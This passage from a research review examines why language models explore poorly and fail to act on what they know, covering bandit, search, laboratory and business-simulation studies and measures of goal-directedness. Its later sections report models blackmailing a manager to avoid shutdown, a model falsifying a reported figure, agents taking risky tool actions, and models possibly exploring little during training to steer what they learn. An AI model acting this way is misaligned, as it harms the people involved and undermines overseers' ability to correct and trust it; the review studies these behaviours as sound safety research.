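Training on a goal can also discourage exploration, as it did for the small model in *Look Before You Leap*. The contrast with PAPRIKA suggests that the choice of training tasks matters, because most of PAPRIKA's tasks require gathering information first. No one has yet trained a model this way and then tested it on an unfamiliar task where exploring means giving up reward and early results can be misleading, the kind of task on which the untrained models did worst.

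## Do reasoning models explore better?

Reasoning models get much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where software can check the answers. These tasks rarely require a model to give up reward to learn something, so any improvement in exploration has to carry over from a different skill. Long reasoning has helped models use the evidence they have more than it has helped them gather new evidence, and in some search tasks it has made their results worse.

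The cleanest comparisons use the same model with more and less reasoning. They measure the effect of reasoning while the model is choosing, but not the effect of its training, because the same trained model makes both sets of choices. Comparing an ordinary model with a separately trained thinking version includes the effect of training, along with any other differences between the two.

### Bandits and buttons

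Zhang and colleagues, who compared language models with people on bandits, varied how much o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash could think. In the simpler task, two arms had fixed average rewards and each game lasted ten rounds. In the harder one, the average rewards of four arms drifted over 300 rounds, so a good arm could turn into a bad one. They fitted this formula to the choices:

$$P(k) \propto e^{\beta\,(Q_k + \varphi S_k + \rho I_k)}$$

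Q is the estimated reward of arm k and S is the uncertainty of that estimate. I is 1 if the agent chose the arm in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so ρ measures simple repetition. The learning model fitted to the two-planet experiments had no such term. A positive φ means the agent favours uncertain arms, which is directed exploration. A lower β means its choices are more random.

In the two-armed task, more thinking raised φ in both models, to above the human level in o3-mini and close to it in Gemini. But this task was easy, because the arms' averages differed so much relative to the noise that pulling each arm once would identify the better one about 90% of the time.

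When the rewards of four arms drifted over time, φ rose again, but the models still did almost no effective directed exploration. Thinking still lowered their regret, probably because they chose at random less often and so wasted fewer rounds on bad arms. People did best, and Gemini did better than the standard bandit algorithms, though beating those algorithms means less here than usual because they assume that rewards don't drift.

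A second fitted model describes exploration as random noise that shrinks as the agent gains experience. After n pulls, the noise in an arm's score is proportional to 1/(n + 1)^α, and an α of 0.5 is ideal in theory. Gemini's α was 0.288 without thinking and 0.391 with it, so thinking improved Gemini partly by making it explore less. After 15 pulls, its noise would fall to 45% of the starting level without thinking and 34% with it; the ideal is 25%.

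By the same measure, o3-mini explored too little and settled on whichever arm led early. This seems to contradict its high φ, but the second model has no separate bonus for uncertain arms, so its estimates may be wrong for an agent that deliberately tries both arms and then stops exploring.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, separated the two skills more directly, using the game in which an agent tests four buttons and then names the odd one out. They replaced each agent's final answer with the best answer its own evidence supported. Any improvement measures how much performance the agent lost by misusing its evidence, and the remaining gap to a near-optimal player measures how much it lost by choosing poor tests.

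People named the right button in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5-mini. The most skilled quarter of people did about seven percentage points better. The best reasoning models used evidence at least as well as people, but skilled people chose much better tests. Only the reasoning models did better in longer games, which suggests the other models couldn't use the extra evidence.

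Longer reasoning slightly improved the choice of tests, but part of that gain may have come from making fewer invalid choices rather than from better exploration. Some buttons were unavailable in each round, and models that reasoned for longer chose them less often.

### More effort can lower the score

JafariRaviz and colleagues ran three small models on their search tasks at two levels of reasoning. The GPT-5 models went from minimal to medium effort, and Qwen3-8B went from no reasoning to at most 2,048 tokens of it. These are the scores with 48 queries:

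| Model | Hill | Tree | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.77 → 0.58 | 0.64 → 0.54 | 0.67 → 0.66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.31 → 0.48 | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.62 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 → 0.29 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.48 → 0.54 |

Across all query budgets, more reasoning lowered the score in 14 of 21 comparisons. GPT-5-mini did worse in all seven of its comparisons. Its drop on the hill task is unlikely to be chance, because its score also fell with 36 queries, from 0.85 to 0.61. GPT-5-nano's gain on the hill task is less certain, because it was only 0.07 with 36 queries. Qwen3-8B had the clearest gain, from 0.68 to 0.85 on the tree with 60 queries.

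Splitting GPT-5-mini's budget of 48 queries into two runs of 24 raised its hill score at medium effort from 0.58 to 0.84. Since a run that misses the tall peak scores at most 0.24, each short run must have found the peak about 54% of the time, compared with about 45% for a run of 48. The second half of a long run apparently added almost nothing. This may be because the model reasoned carefully about the hill it was already on, but nobody has checked its reasoning for this.

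### Meaning to explore

Models can also fail to explore even when their reasoning favours exploration. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three open-weight models choose laboratory experiments, with results taken from seven existing datasets. For example, a model could test 100 of about 149,000 variants of the protein GB1 in ten batches, and its prompt listed every earlier result.

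The reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases. But the strength of a model's stated intention to explore was unrelated to how unusual its chosen experiments were or how far they were from earlier ones. The models chose the candidates that their reasoning favoured, so Akke and colleagues describe a gap between intention and ability rather than between intention and action. The models tried to explore but couldn't identify the experiments that would provide new information.

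The models stayed even closer to candidates already in the record with reasoning on than with it off. A second measure, based on a statistical model's uncertainty, doesn't show that reasoning hurt exploration. By that measure, the models without reasoning were at least as cautious as directed evolution, a simple method that changes one part of the best candidate at a time.

To test whether the record caused this, Akke and colleagues removed it from the prompt and let the models learn only through a statistical tool. The models then chose much more uncertain candidates, and their choices matched their intentions better. Some of this change must be due to the tool, which recommended candidates and could be set to favour uncertain ones. Removing the record had no clear effect on the final scores, so the extra exploration didn't reliably improve them. With so few experiments and so many candidates,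 staying near a good candidate can be sensible.

On this explanation, these models mostly failed to identify where the useful uncertainty was, whereas Gemma2 correctly marked the untried buttons in its bandit task but didn't choose them. Telling the models to explore didn't change any of the exploration measures. Giving them a tool that estimated uncertainty helped, but only partly.

### The case of Little Alchemy

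The most striking evidence that reasoning models explore better is o1's score in Little Alchemy 2, which was about four times the human average. Some elements in this game lead to far more new elements than others. "Human" leads to 83, for example, and "alien" to only one. Pan and colleagues found that ordinary models chose elements mainly by how little they had used them, a criterion much like UCB's bonus, while people also considered what an element might lead to.

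Pan and colleagues also used a classifier to label each sentence of reasoning from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o's reasoning was short, while R1 kept returning to possible combinations and past attempts. The researchers take this as a sign that slower reasoning supports better exploration.

O1's lead is weaker evidence that reasoning improves exploration than its size suggests. Its training also differed from that of the other models. Lists of working combinations are easy to find online, so a stronger model may remember more of them. The game is also deterministic, like those in ARC-AGI-3, so it doesn't test how a player copes with unlucky early results. Still, the result shows that a reasoning model can search a large space well when its general knowledge is a good guide.

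### Does reasoning help models act on what they know?

*From Knowing to Acting* compares a model's judgments about tool use with its actions. In one test, the model judges which tools a task needs without doing the task. In another, it does the task and can call tools freely.

These results are for two versions of Qwen3-235B, one trained to answer directly and one trained to think first. All figures are percentages of tasks, except the gap, which is "only judgement right" minus "only action right", in percentage points.

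| Tasks and version | Both right | Only judgement right | Only action right | Both wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools needed, direct | 53.2 | 43.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | +42.6 |
| Tools needed, thinking | 92.2 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | +2.0 |
| No tools needed, direct | 6.3 | 1.8 | 38.9 | 53.0 | −37.2 |
| No tools needed, thinking | 4.8 | 19.9 | 13.6 | 61.8 | +6.3 |

When a task needed tools, the thinking version nearly always called the right ones, and the gap fell from 42.58 points to 1.96. The researchers conclude that thinking turns correct judgements into the right calls.

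The other half of the table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that thinking just made the model more likely to call tools. When no tools were needed, the direct version acted correctly in 45% of tasks and the thinking version in only 18%. A greater tendency to call tools would explain both this drop and the improvement on tasks that needed tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed in the same directions when allowed to think, though by less, and Qwen3.5 barely changed.

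The direct version's "knowledge" of when tools are needed is also doubtful. It judged correctly in 97% of the tasks that needed tools but only 8% of those that didn't, so it judged tools necessary almost regardless of the task. Much of the 42.58-point gap may therefore come from the model judging tools necessary by default and then not calling them, rather than from a failure to act on knowledge.

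The gap between judgement and action can grow because a model's judgement improves. In tasks where only some steps needed tools, GPT-4o had a gap of zero because it got both the judgement and the action wrong 89% of the time, and its few other errors cancelled out. GPT-5 judged correctly in 82% of these tasks but acted correctly in only 9%, a gap of 73 points. GPT-5 therefore scores far worse on this measure, even though its judgements were much more accurate than GPT-4o's and its actions slightly more accurate.

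### Does training on checked answers narrow a model's outputs?

In reinforcement learning on checked answers, a model writes several solutions to each problem, software marks them, and an update makes the correct ones more likely. Researchers worry that this concentrates the model on a few favourite approaches. They test for it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

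$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) is 17.5%, but with 100 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

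Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the original model overtook the trained one once both had enough attempts, as *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) recounts. One likely cause is that training sees only a small sample of solutions. If a correct approach appears 5% of the time and the model writes eight solutions, it will miss that approach in 66% of batches, while more common approaches keep gaining probability. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) describes how such random differences build up over many updates. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses a simplified model to predict that the losses fall mainly on problems the original model rarely solves.

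*Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) cites evidence that the randomness of a model's outputs drops sharply near the start of training.

Others dispute that training only narrows what a model can do. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) accepts that pass@k often falls at high k but attributes this to training for too long. It argues that the model learns to solve new problems, but later updates hide the gain by concentrating its outputs. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points to a different obstacle, the lack of any reward to learn from on problems the model never solves. It proposes a curriculum, or planned progression of training problems. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the loss of variety is unavoidable, and less about whether the usual training causes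 it.

Exploring well over a series of choices doesn't require much variety. UCB1 picks the same arm whenever it is given the same record (apart from ties), yet it explores well because it favors arms it has tried less often. A model with less varied choices could also explore well if it had learned to seek out uncertain options. It would still lose the accidental exploration that comes from random choices, and separate runs would be more alike, so restarting would help less.

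The more worrying possibility is that training removes the less common first steps. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes a model that never starts down a valid path from one that starts and then goes wrong, and its title implies that the narrowing happens at the start. An agent with that fault might never consider the option it needs to test. But the paper's experiments used small models on mathematics problems, so it is unclear whether the fault carries over to bandits or games. Measuring pass@k and bandit play in the same model before and after training would help show whether it does.

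### What about the models of late 2026?

ARC-AGI-3 is the only test discussed so far that covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, and all three scored above 97%. Poor exploration of unfamiliar games with fixed rules, which was nearly universal in March 2026, has therefore not persisted in the strongest models. The evidence for the other findings comes from older or smaller models:

| Finding | Newest models tested | Result |
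|---|---|---|
| Stopping too early when exploring buildings from their own notes | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | Persists in the first two, but not in Gemini |
| Poor balance between new candidates and re-tests when results are noisy | GPT-6.1 Sol | Mixed |
| Acting against a correct judgement about tools | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4 | Persists |
| Choosing experiments too close to earlier ones | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Persists, with or without reasoning |
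| Settling early on one of two options with noisy results | GPT-5 | Persists |
| Lower search scores with more reasoning | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-8B | Mixed |
| Acting against their own UCB scores | Gemma2 27B, Qwen2.5-7B | Present in both |

GPT-6.1 Sol's performance in the artificial protein task suggests that near-perfect game scores don't show whether reasoning models explore well when results are noisy. The most useful experiment to repeat would be the five-armed bandit on which GPT-4 failed, run for several hundred rounds at different levels of reasoning effort.

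## What do these failures show about goal pursuit and risk?

These failures could be evidence that language models pursue the goals people give them only weakly. The argument has three steps:

1. An agent pursuing the highest total reward over many rounds explores whenever the value of information exceeds its cost.
2. Language models told to maximise reward often don't explore in such cases, even after working out that they should.
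3. They therefore pursue the assigned goal weakly.

The conclusion matters for safety because many accounts of dangerous AI assume a system that pursues a goal persistently and by every means it has. But a model might also fail to explore for reasons that have little to do with its goals.

### When greedy choice is right

An ideal agent explores whenever the information is worth more than the reward given up to get it, but this happens less often than one might think. Exploring is pointless in the last round, and it can waste rounds when there are many arms. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* puts the threshold at about √T arms, where T is the number of rounds. With many more arms than that, even trying each one once gives up too much reward. Running UCB on only √T randomly chosen arms gives regret that grows about as slowly as possible.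 In simulations, the plain greedy algorithm did better still. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) recommends greedy choice for many problems of this kind.

Schmied and colleagues measured coverage mostly on bandits with 10 or 20 arms and 50 steps. Both arm counts exceed the square root of 50, which is about 7, so these problems count as many-armed. The larger Gemma2 models tried six or seven of ten arms, and about nine of 20, which is close to the number the theory suggests sampling. The match may be a coincidence, because the theory describes how regret grows in the long run and assumes that a fair number of arms come close to the best possible reward. Regret also fell when the harness made the models try every arm. Still, stopping after seven arms in such a short run is weak evidence about a model's goals. GPT-4's failures are better evidence, because its bandit had only five arms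 and ran for up to 500 rounds.

### Is it lack of ability or lack of effort?

A weak chess player may want to win as much as a strong one, so poor results don't show weak pursuit of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the propensity to use the resources and abilities one has to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

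$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm. If it builds a 16.4 cm tower, it gains 1.4 of the 2 cm it could have gained over random choice, so its score is 0.7. A model that measures less well and could reach only 16 cm would score 1 by building a 16 cm tower.

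In their version of this task, blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%. The prompt explained that repeated measurements would improve the estimate. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. To get the "full use" figure for the tower task, they then simulated an agent that made errors of that size and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

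This is a cleaner test of information-gathering than a bandit, because a measurement takes a step but doesn't lower the score. Most of the eight models, all released by early 2025, scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of similar height. It measured each of the five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then went ahead without doing so. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be, so the errors were clearly large. Averaging 16 readings of each block would have cut the typical error to a quarter. This is both an exploration failure and a knowing-doing gap, like Gemma2's bandit choices.

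Everitt and colleagues found that longer prompts didn't explain the shortfall. They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out building plans about as well within a larger task as they did separately. For at least those two models, the shortfall was mainly in gathering information.

The method assumes that combining subtasks requires no ability beyond those needed for each one. But measuring five blocks and planning with the results also requires tracking which estimates are still poor, and a model that is bad at this would look unmotivated. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also excluded reasoning models, which kept generating the environment's replies themselves.

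Under the same definition, Gemma2's failure to follow its own UCB scores in the bandit experiments would count as weak pursuit of the goal only if the model could pick the highest number from such a list when that is the whole task. Schmied and colleagues do not report testing this.

### Strong pursuit of something else

The greedy algorithm is a very good way to get reward in the next round. An agent that behaves greedily could be pursuing total reward weakly or immediate reward strongly, and we may not be able to tell which from its choices alone.

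The models may also have been pursuing other aims. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish tasks promptly, which would conflict with measuring every block many times. Their score counts only the goal stated in the prompt, so a model that balanced this goal against speed would score below 1 even if it balanced them well. A model may also aim to continue the text plausibly, which fits the smallest Gemma2 model's tendency to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its record.

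A preference for speed over accuracy, of the kind a prompt can adjust, explains only part of the models' shortfall. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it" and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. But even the encouraged model's towers were well short of what its measuring skill allowed.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measurement can settle such questions objectively. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese in a maze might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and these goals can be divided into ever finer ones. If the maze has no cheese, every path is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model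 fits an agent, not a property the agent has independently of that model.

The two-planet bandit has a problem like the one with the missing cheese. Both planets are equally good, so a model's habit of staying on one is almost no evidence about whether it is pursuing reward.

The ambiguity between finer and coarser goals matters less when the candidate goals predict different behaviour. An agent pursuing total reward should explore more when told it has 1,000 rounds than when told it has ten, while an agent pursuing immediate reward should not. One description can then predict the agent's behaviour better than another, even if neither is the only correct one. That is enough for most safety purposes, where people need to know what an agent will do next. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that Everitt and colleagues' approach could in theory handle some of the problem cases they raise, because it accounts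 for what the agent can do.

### One disposition or many?

If weak goal pursuit were a fixed trait, a model should show it to a similar degree across prompts and tasks. Everitt and colleagues found some consistency among the models they tested, which ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks and in nearly the same order on how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. But all of these tasks used the same simulated blocks.

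The wider evidence is less consistent. GPT-4 explored well with one bandit prompt and badly with most others. The 27B Gemma2 model tried many more buttons when their names were numbers instead of colours, although the change added no information about rewards and did not alter its goal.

A model can rank below another in most settings and still vary a lot between settings. The results are therefore better evidence of how a model behaves with a given prompt and harness than of how strongly it pursues goals in general.

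### Looking for the goal inside the model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behaviour and the activations of gpt-oss-20b. The model had to navigate to a goal square in grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, with walls ranging from none to a full maze. It received the whole grid as text at every step.

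The agent's moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. One would expect this of an agent that is aiming at the goal square and limited by its skill, since a habit such as preferring to move right would show up when the grid is reflected. In grids where the agent first had to collect a key to open a door, it succeeded every time.

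The model also pursued useless keys. When the grid had no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, it picked up the key in 67% of runs, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The detour rarely stopped it from reaching the goal, so pursuing the key seems to have competed with the assigned goal without replacing it.

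To find out what the model took the grid to look like, they trained a probe to predict what was in each cell from the model's activations. The probe was right about 70% of the time, and put the agent and the goal near their true positions. Arghal and colleagues then checked each move against both the real grid and this decoded map. These results are averages over the five grid sizes:

| Walls | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
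|---|---|---|---|
| Few (density 0.2) | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Many (density 0.6) | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| Full maze (density 1) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the actual grid were correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

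This is the right kind of test, but the model may not act on the decoded map. If it did, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the real grid, but overall they fit it slightly worse. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing the probe to choose one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid did, but more candidates also make it easier for a move to count as right. Changing the activations at one layer had no reliable effect on the model's moves, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information the probe reads. *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a follow-up in the same kind of grid, found that available information doesn't always determine the agent's action.

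The study also provides little evidence about exploration, because Arghal and colleagues removed it from the task. They first tried grids in which the agent could see only three cells around it. The model revisited places it had already been, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. Neither high reasoning effort nor including its earlier reasoning in the prompt helped. GPT-5.1-Thinking avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. The models' reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step and hardly ever with past moves, which the researchers call "tunnel vision". They suspect that the models had little training on similar problems.

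When gpt-oss-20b could see its goal, it moved towards it fairly reliably, but it did badly when it had to find the goal, even though the instruction to reach it was the same. This suggests that, for this model at least, the failures came more from a missing skill than from a missing goal.

### No goal, or a goal badly pursued?

The strongest argument that language models lack goals is based on what exploration requires. An agent can collect reward by repeating whatever worked before, without representing its total future reward. But the only reason to give up a known reward to try an unknown option is what the agent could gain later. Exploration is therefore one of the few behaviours that would distinguish an agent pursuing a long-term goal from a set of habits that collect reward, and it's where models fail most. Their failures also depend on details that would be irrelevant to any plausible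 goal, such as whether an action is labelled with the letter A. If we can predict a model's choices equally well by assuming that it continues familiar patterns, then assuming that it wants reward adds nothing.

On the opposing view, the model has the goal but pursues it badly. The best evidence is that models do better when software gives them information but no added reason to pursue the goal. Agents given a list of unvisited cells reached the goal far more often, and Gemma2 used the results of forced trials well. If these models had no tendency to pursue the goal, better information should not have helped them so much.

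Human behaviour gives another reason not to infer from these failures that a model has no goals. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* cites meta-analyses in which roughly half of the people who intended to adopt a healthy behaviour, such as exercising more, didn't follow through. We don't conclude from this that they had no wish to be healthy. The review *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* treats intentions as real causes of behaviour that rarely, if ever, explain all of it.

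The comparison shows only that an agent can have a goal and still fail to act on what it knows, because the causes may be different. A person who intends to exercise has to keep to that intention through weeks of tiredness and distraction, while Gemma2 wrote its scores a few lines before it chose a button.

Adults also explore less than children. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, argues that a long, protected childhood lets people explore widely before they have to produce results. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* explains that exploring less can make sense later because adults already know more about the world and have less time to use what they learn. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model at the start of a bandit task, when it has no information about the arms and all its rounds remain.

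Neither view fits every model. Copying habits explain much of what the smallest Gemma2 model did in the bandit task, so there is little need to credit it with a goal there. Poor execution is the better explanation for larger models that improve sharply once they have a good record. The evidence supports the conclusion that models often fail to use their abilities when a task requires them to gather information first, and that how often they fail depends heavily on the setting. This is narrower than the original conclusion, because it doesn't show that models pursue all goals weakly.

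### Do weak explorers make safer agents?

An agent that explores badly will struggle with any long project in unfamiliar surroundings, including a harmful one. Someone trying to break into a computer network, for example, has to probe many possible weaknesses and abandon those that lead nowhere. Everitt and colleagues describe excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for an AI to pursue a long-term goal by unethical or unsafe means. On that view, the failures described here offer some protection against such behavior.

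Poor exploration offers only limited protection. The strongest models went from failing the ARC-AGI-3 games to mastering them within months, and software can supply much of the exploration that a weaker model lacks. Some harmful actions also need no exploration. In one scenario from Anthropic's 2025 tests of "agentic misalignment", a model working as an agent in a fictional company read emails revealing that a manager planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail, and the emails contained all the information they needed to do it.

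Early commitment and unused knowledge can cause accidents. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on recent models. In its simulation, SMB Bench, a model buys fresh produce for a wholesaler for 90 days. When a restaurant doesn't receive its full order, it gradually orders less. The model can prevent this by setting a rule to buy missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the usual price. The model starts each morning in a new conversation, with its own notes and access to the business records.

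Only three of 16 models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 per run. GPT-6 Astra made $7,749, Gemini 4 Carbon $7,703 and Claude Fable 5.2 $7,275. A program following standard wholesale practice made $10,795.

Bansal and colleagues examined the notes of nine of the models. In 107 of 136 cases where a model had written down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. The models were too cautious even for food that spoils, since the runs that bought less also earned less. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days, kept ordering too little, and ran out again on nine of the next ten days. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol raised their orders in only 8 of 50 cases where they had noted a need for more stock. When Bansal and colleagues replayed those cases with the orders placed, the business did better by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.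 The replay shows that the unused advice was good, which a mismatch between notes and actions can't show by itself.

The figures on lost customers are harder to interpret. Customers reacted to missed deliveries in 323 runs. The model connected falling orders to its own shortfalls in 69 of these, and extended protection to every customer within three days in only 12 of those 69. But a model that protected its customers from the start had fewer shortfalls to diagnose and no need to change course. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon was protecting all of its customers' orders and GPT-6 Astra was protecting 93.5%. So 12 in 323 greatly understates how often the models protected customers, though acting promptly on a correct diagnosis in 12 of 69 runs is still a low rate.

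One run with Claude Opus 5.5 shows how settling on an explanation too soon can delay action. On day 33, the model blamed falling orders on outside demand, and it didn't turn on the protection until day 71. Like the models that Deb and Krishnan tested on disrupted supply chains, it noticed a problem long before it did anything useful about it. Similar delays could do much more harm in a hospital or a power plant than in a simulated grocery business.

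### Knowing a rule and breaking it

Developers often learn about a model's values by asking it whether an action is dangerous, whether a lie is acceptable, or what an assistant should do in a given situation. The knowing-doing gap is a reason not to rely on the answers, because a model that can state a rule may still break it when it acts.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this with 328 situations in which an agent uses tools, such as clearing space on a nearly full disk. They ran three tests on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1:

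| Test | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Recognise the danger in a short description | Over 98% |
| Recognise it in the full record of an agent's actions | 60–88% |
| Act safely in the same situation | 5–26% |

The contrast is real but exaggerated. Every situation in the first two tests was dangerous, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed them all. The third test used situations chosen because agents had already acted dangerously in them. Of the original 934 runs, 524 (56%) contained a risky action, and that percentage is a fairer guide to how often agents took risks in this environment.

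The agents were also instructed only to complete the task. Adding safety guidelines raised the average pass rate from 14% to 45%, so much of the original failure may have come from strong pursuit of the task without regard to safety. The bandit results suggest the opposite problem, weak pursuit of the goal, but both can produce a gap between what a model knows and what it does. The gap between recognising danger and avoiding it was no smaller in the stronger models of the time.

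*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared models' actions with their own judgements. In one scenario, a hospital worker can truthfully report an average waiting time of 38 minutes, or enter 29 minutes and secure a bonus that pays for three jobs. OLMo-3-7B consistently judged that the worker should report the truth, but when it played the worker, it entered the false figure in 20 of 32 attempts. In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks, the model usually took the action it had judged wrong.

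The model could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter, and this difference in format may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because the gap was smaller in matched scenarios that had the same difference in format but no pressure. Llama 3.1 8B also had the gap, while Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b had none that the test could detect. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B start from the same pretrained model, so the difference between them must come from later training.

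Larger models have shown the same pattern with higher stakes, recognising a problem but still pursuing their goal too strongly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the models in Anthropic's blackmail tests had scored well on ordinary safety evaluations and misbehaved only when they had autonomy and conflicting goals. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of the reasoning. The model acknowledges that using an affair as leverage could count as blackmail, then proceeds because a shutdown would prevent it from serving its assigned goal.

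Kutasov and colleagues tried to remove this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of their test scenarios:

| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | 3% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Training on the advice took only a tenth as much text as training on the examples of refusal, and the advice was much less like the test. It also produced the best results on a separate, broader audit. Training on scenarios close to the test improved test results much more than behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Good conduct in one test is therefore limited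 evidence of good conduct in general, though stronger than a correct answer about ethics.

Another risk is that a model learns to recite its developer's principles without following them. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Models that could recall more of the constitution also behaved better in the blackmail test, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models had partly absorbed its principles. But the amount of training also varied, and more training could have improved recall and behaviour separately. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself.

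*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models can go through identical alignment training and end up with different values, depending on their earlier training on text about how they should behave. So a model's statements and the examples in its alignment training are not enough to predict what it will do in a new situation.

### What happens when the gap closes

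Some repairs mainly add safety. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the model check each proposed action, with a short description of the situation to help it recognise danger, and the average pass rate rose from 14% to 69%. The method relies on the checker recognising dangers that the acting model would ignore, so it leaves the knowing-doing gap in place. It also doesn't make the agent better at carrying out its own plans.

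Training a model to act on what it knows is different, because that skill helps it carry out any plan. Bansal and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B on records from simulated businesses and tested it on one it had never seen. After training, it dropped its protection of customers about once per run, down from about six times, and the share of runs that lost more than $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Its ability to recognise one of the main hidden problems, that empty shelves conceal demand, barely changed, so the improvement came mostly from acting more consistently, not from knowing more. Average profit rose by $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the gain in profit is much less certain than the gain in reliability.

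Whether such consistency is good depends on what the model acts on. Reblitz-Richardson found that reasoning about the stakes before acting brought the actions of OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1 closer to the models' own judgements. But when following a written rule would hurt someone outside the conversation, reasoning moved OLMo-3 and gpt-oss-20b towards following it.

Better exploration would similarly help an agent both discover that its first explanation was wrong and find ways around the limits people set. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines a separate concern, that a model might deliberately explore little during training to influence what it learns.

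Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use their measure as a training target and so increase the risk from goal-directed systems. They published it because they think the benefit of understanding the risk outweighs this danger, and because developers already have plenty of reasons to train for persistence. The second reason is convincing. A company that wants a reliable agent will train it to follow through on its plans, whether or not anyone measures goal-directedness. Failure to follow through will then no longer be much of a safeguard, so safety will depend more on which plans the agent forms and who can stop it.
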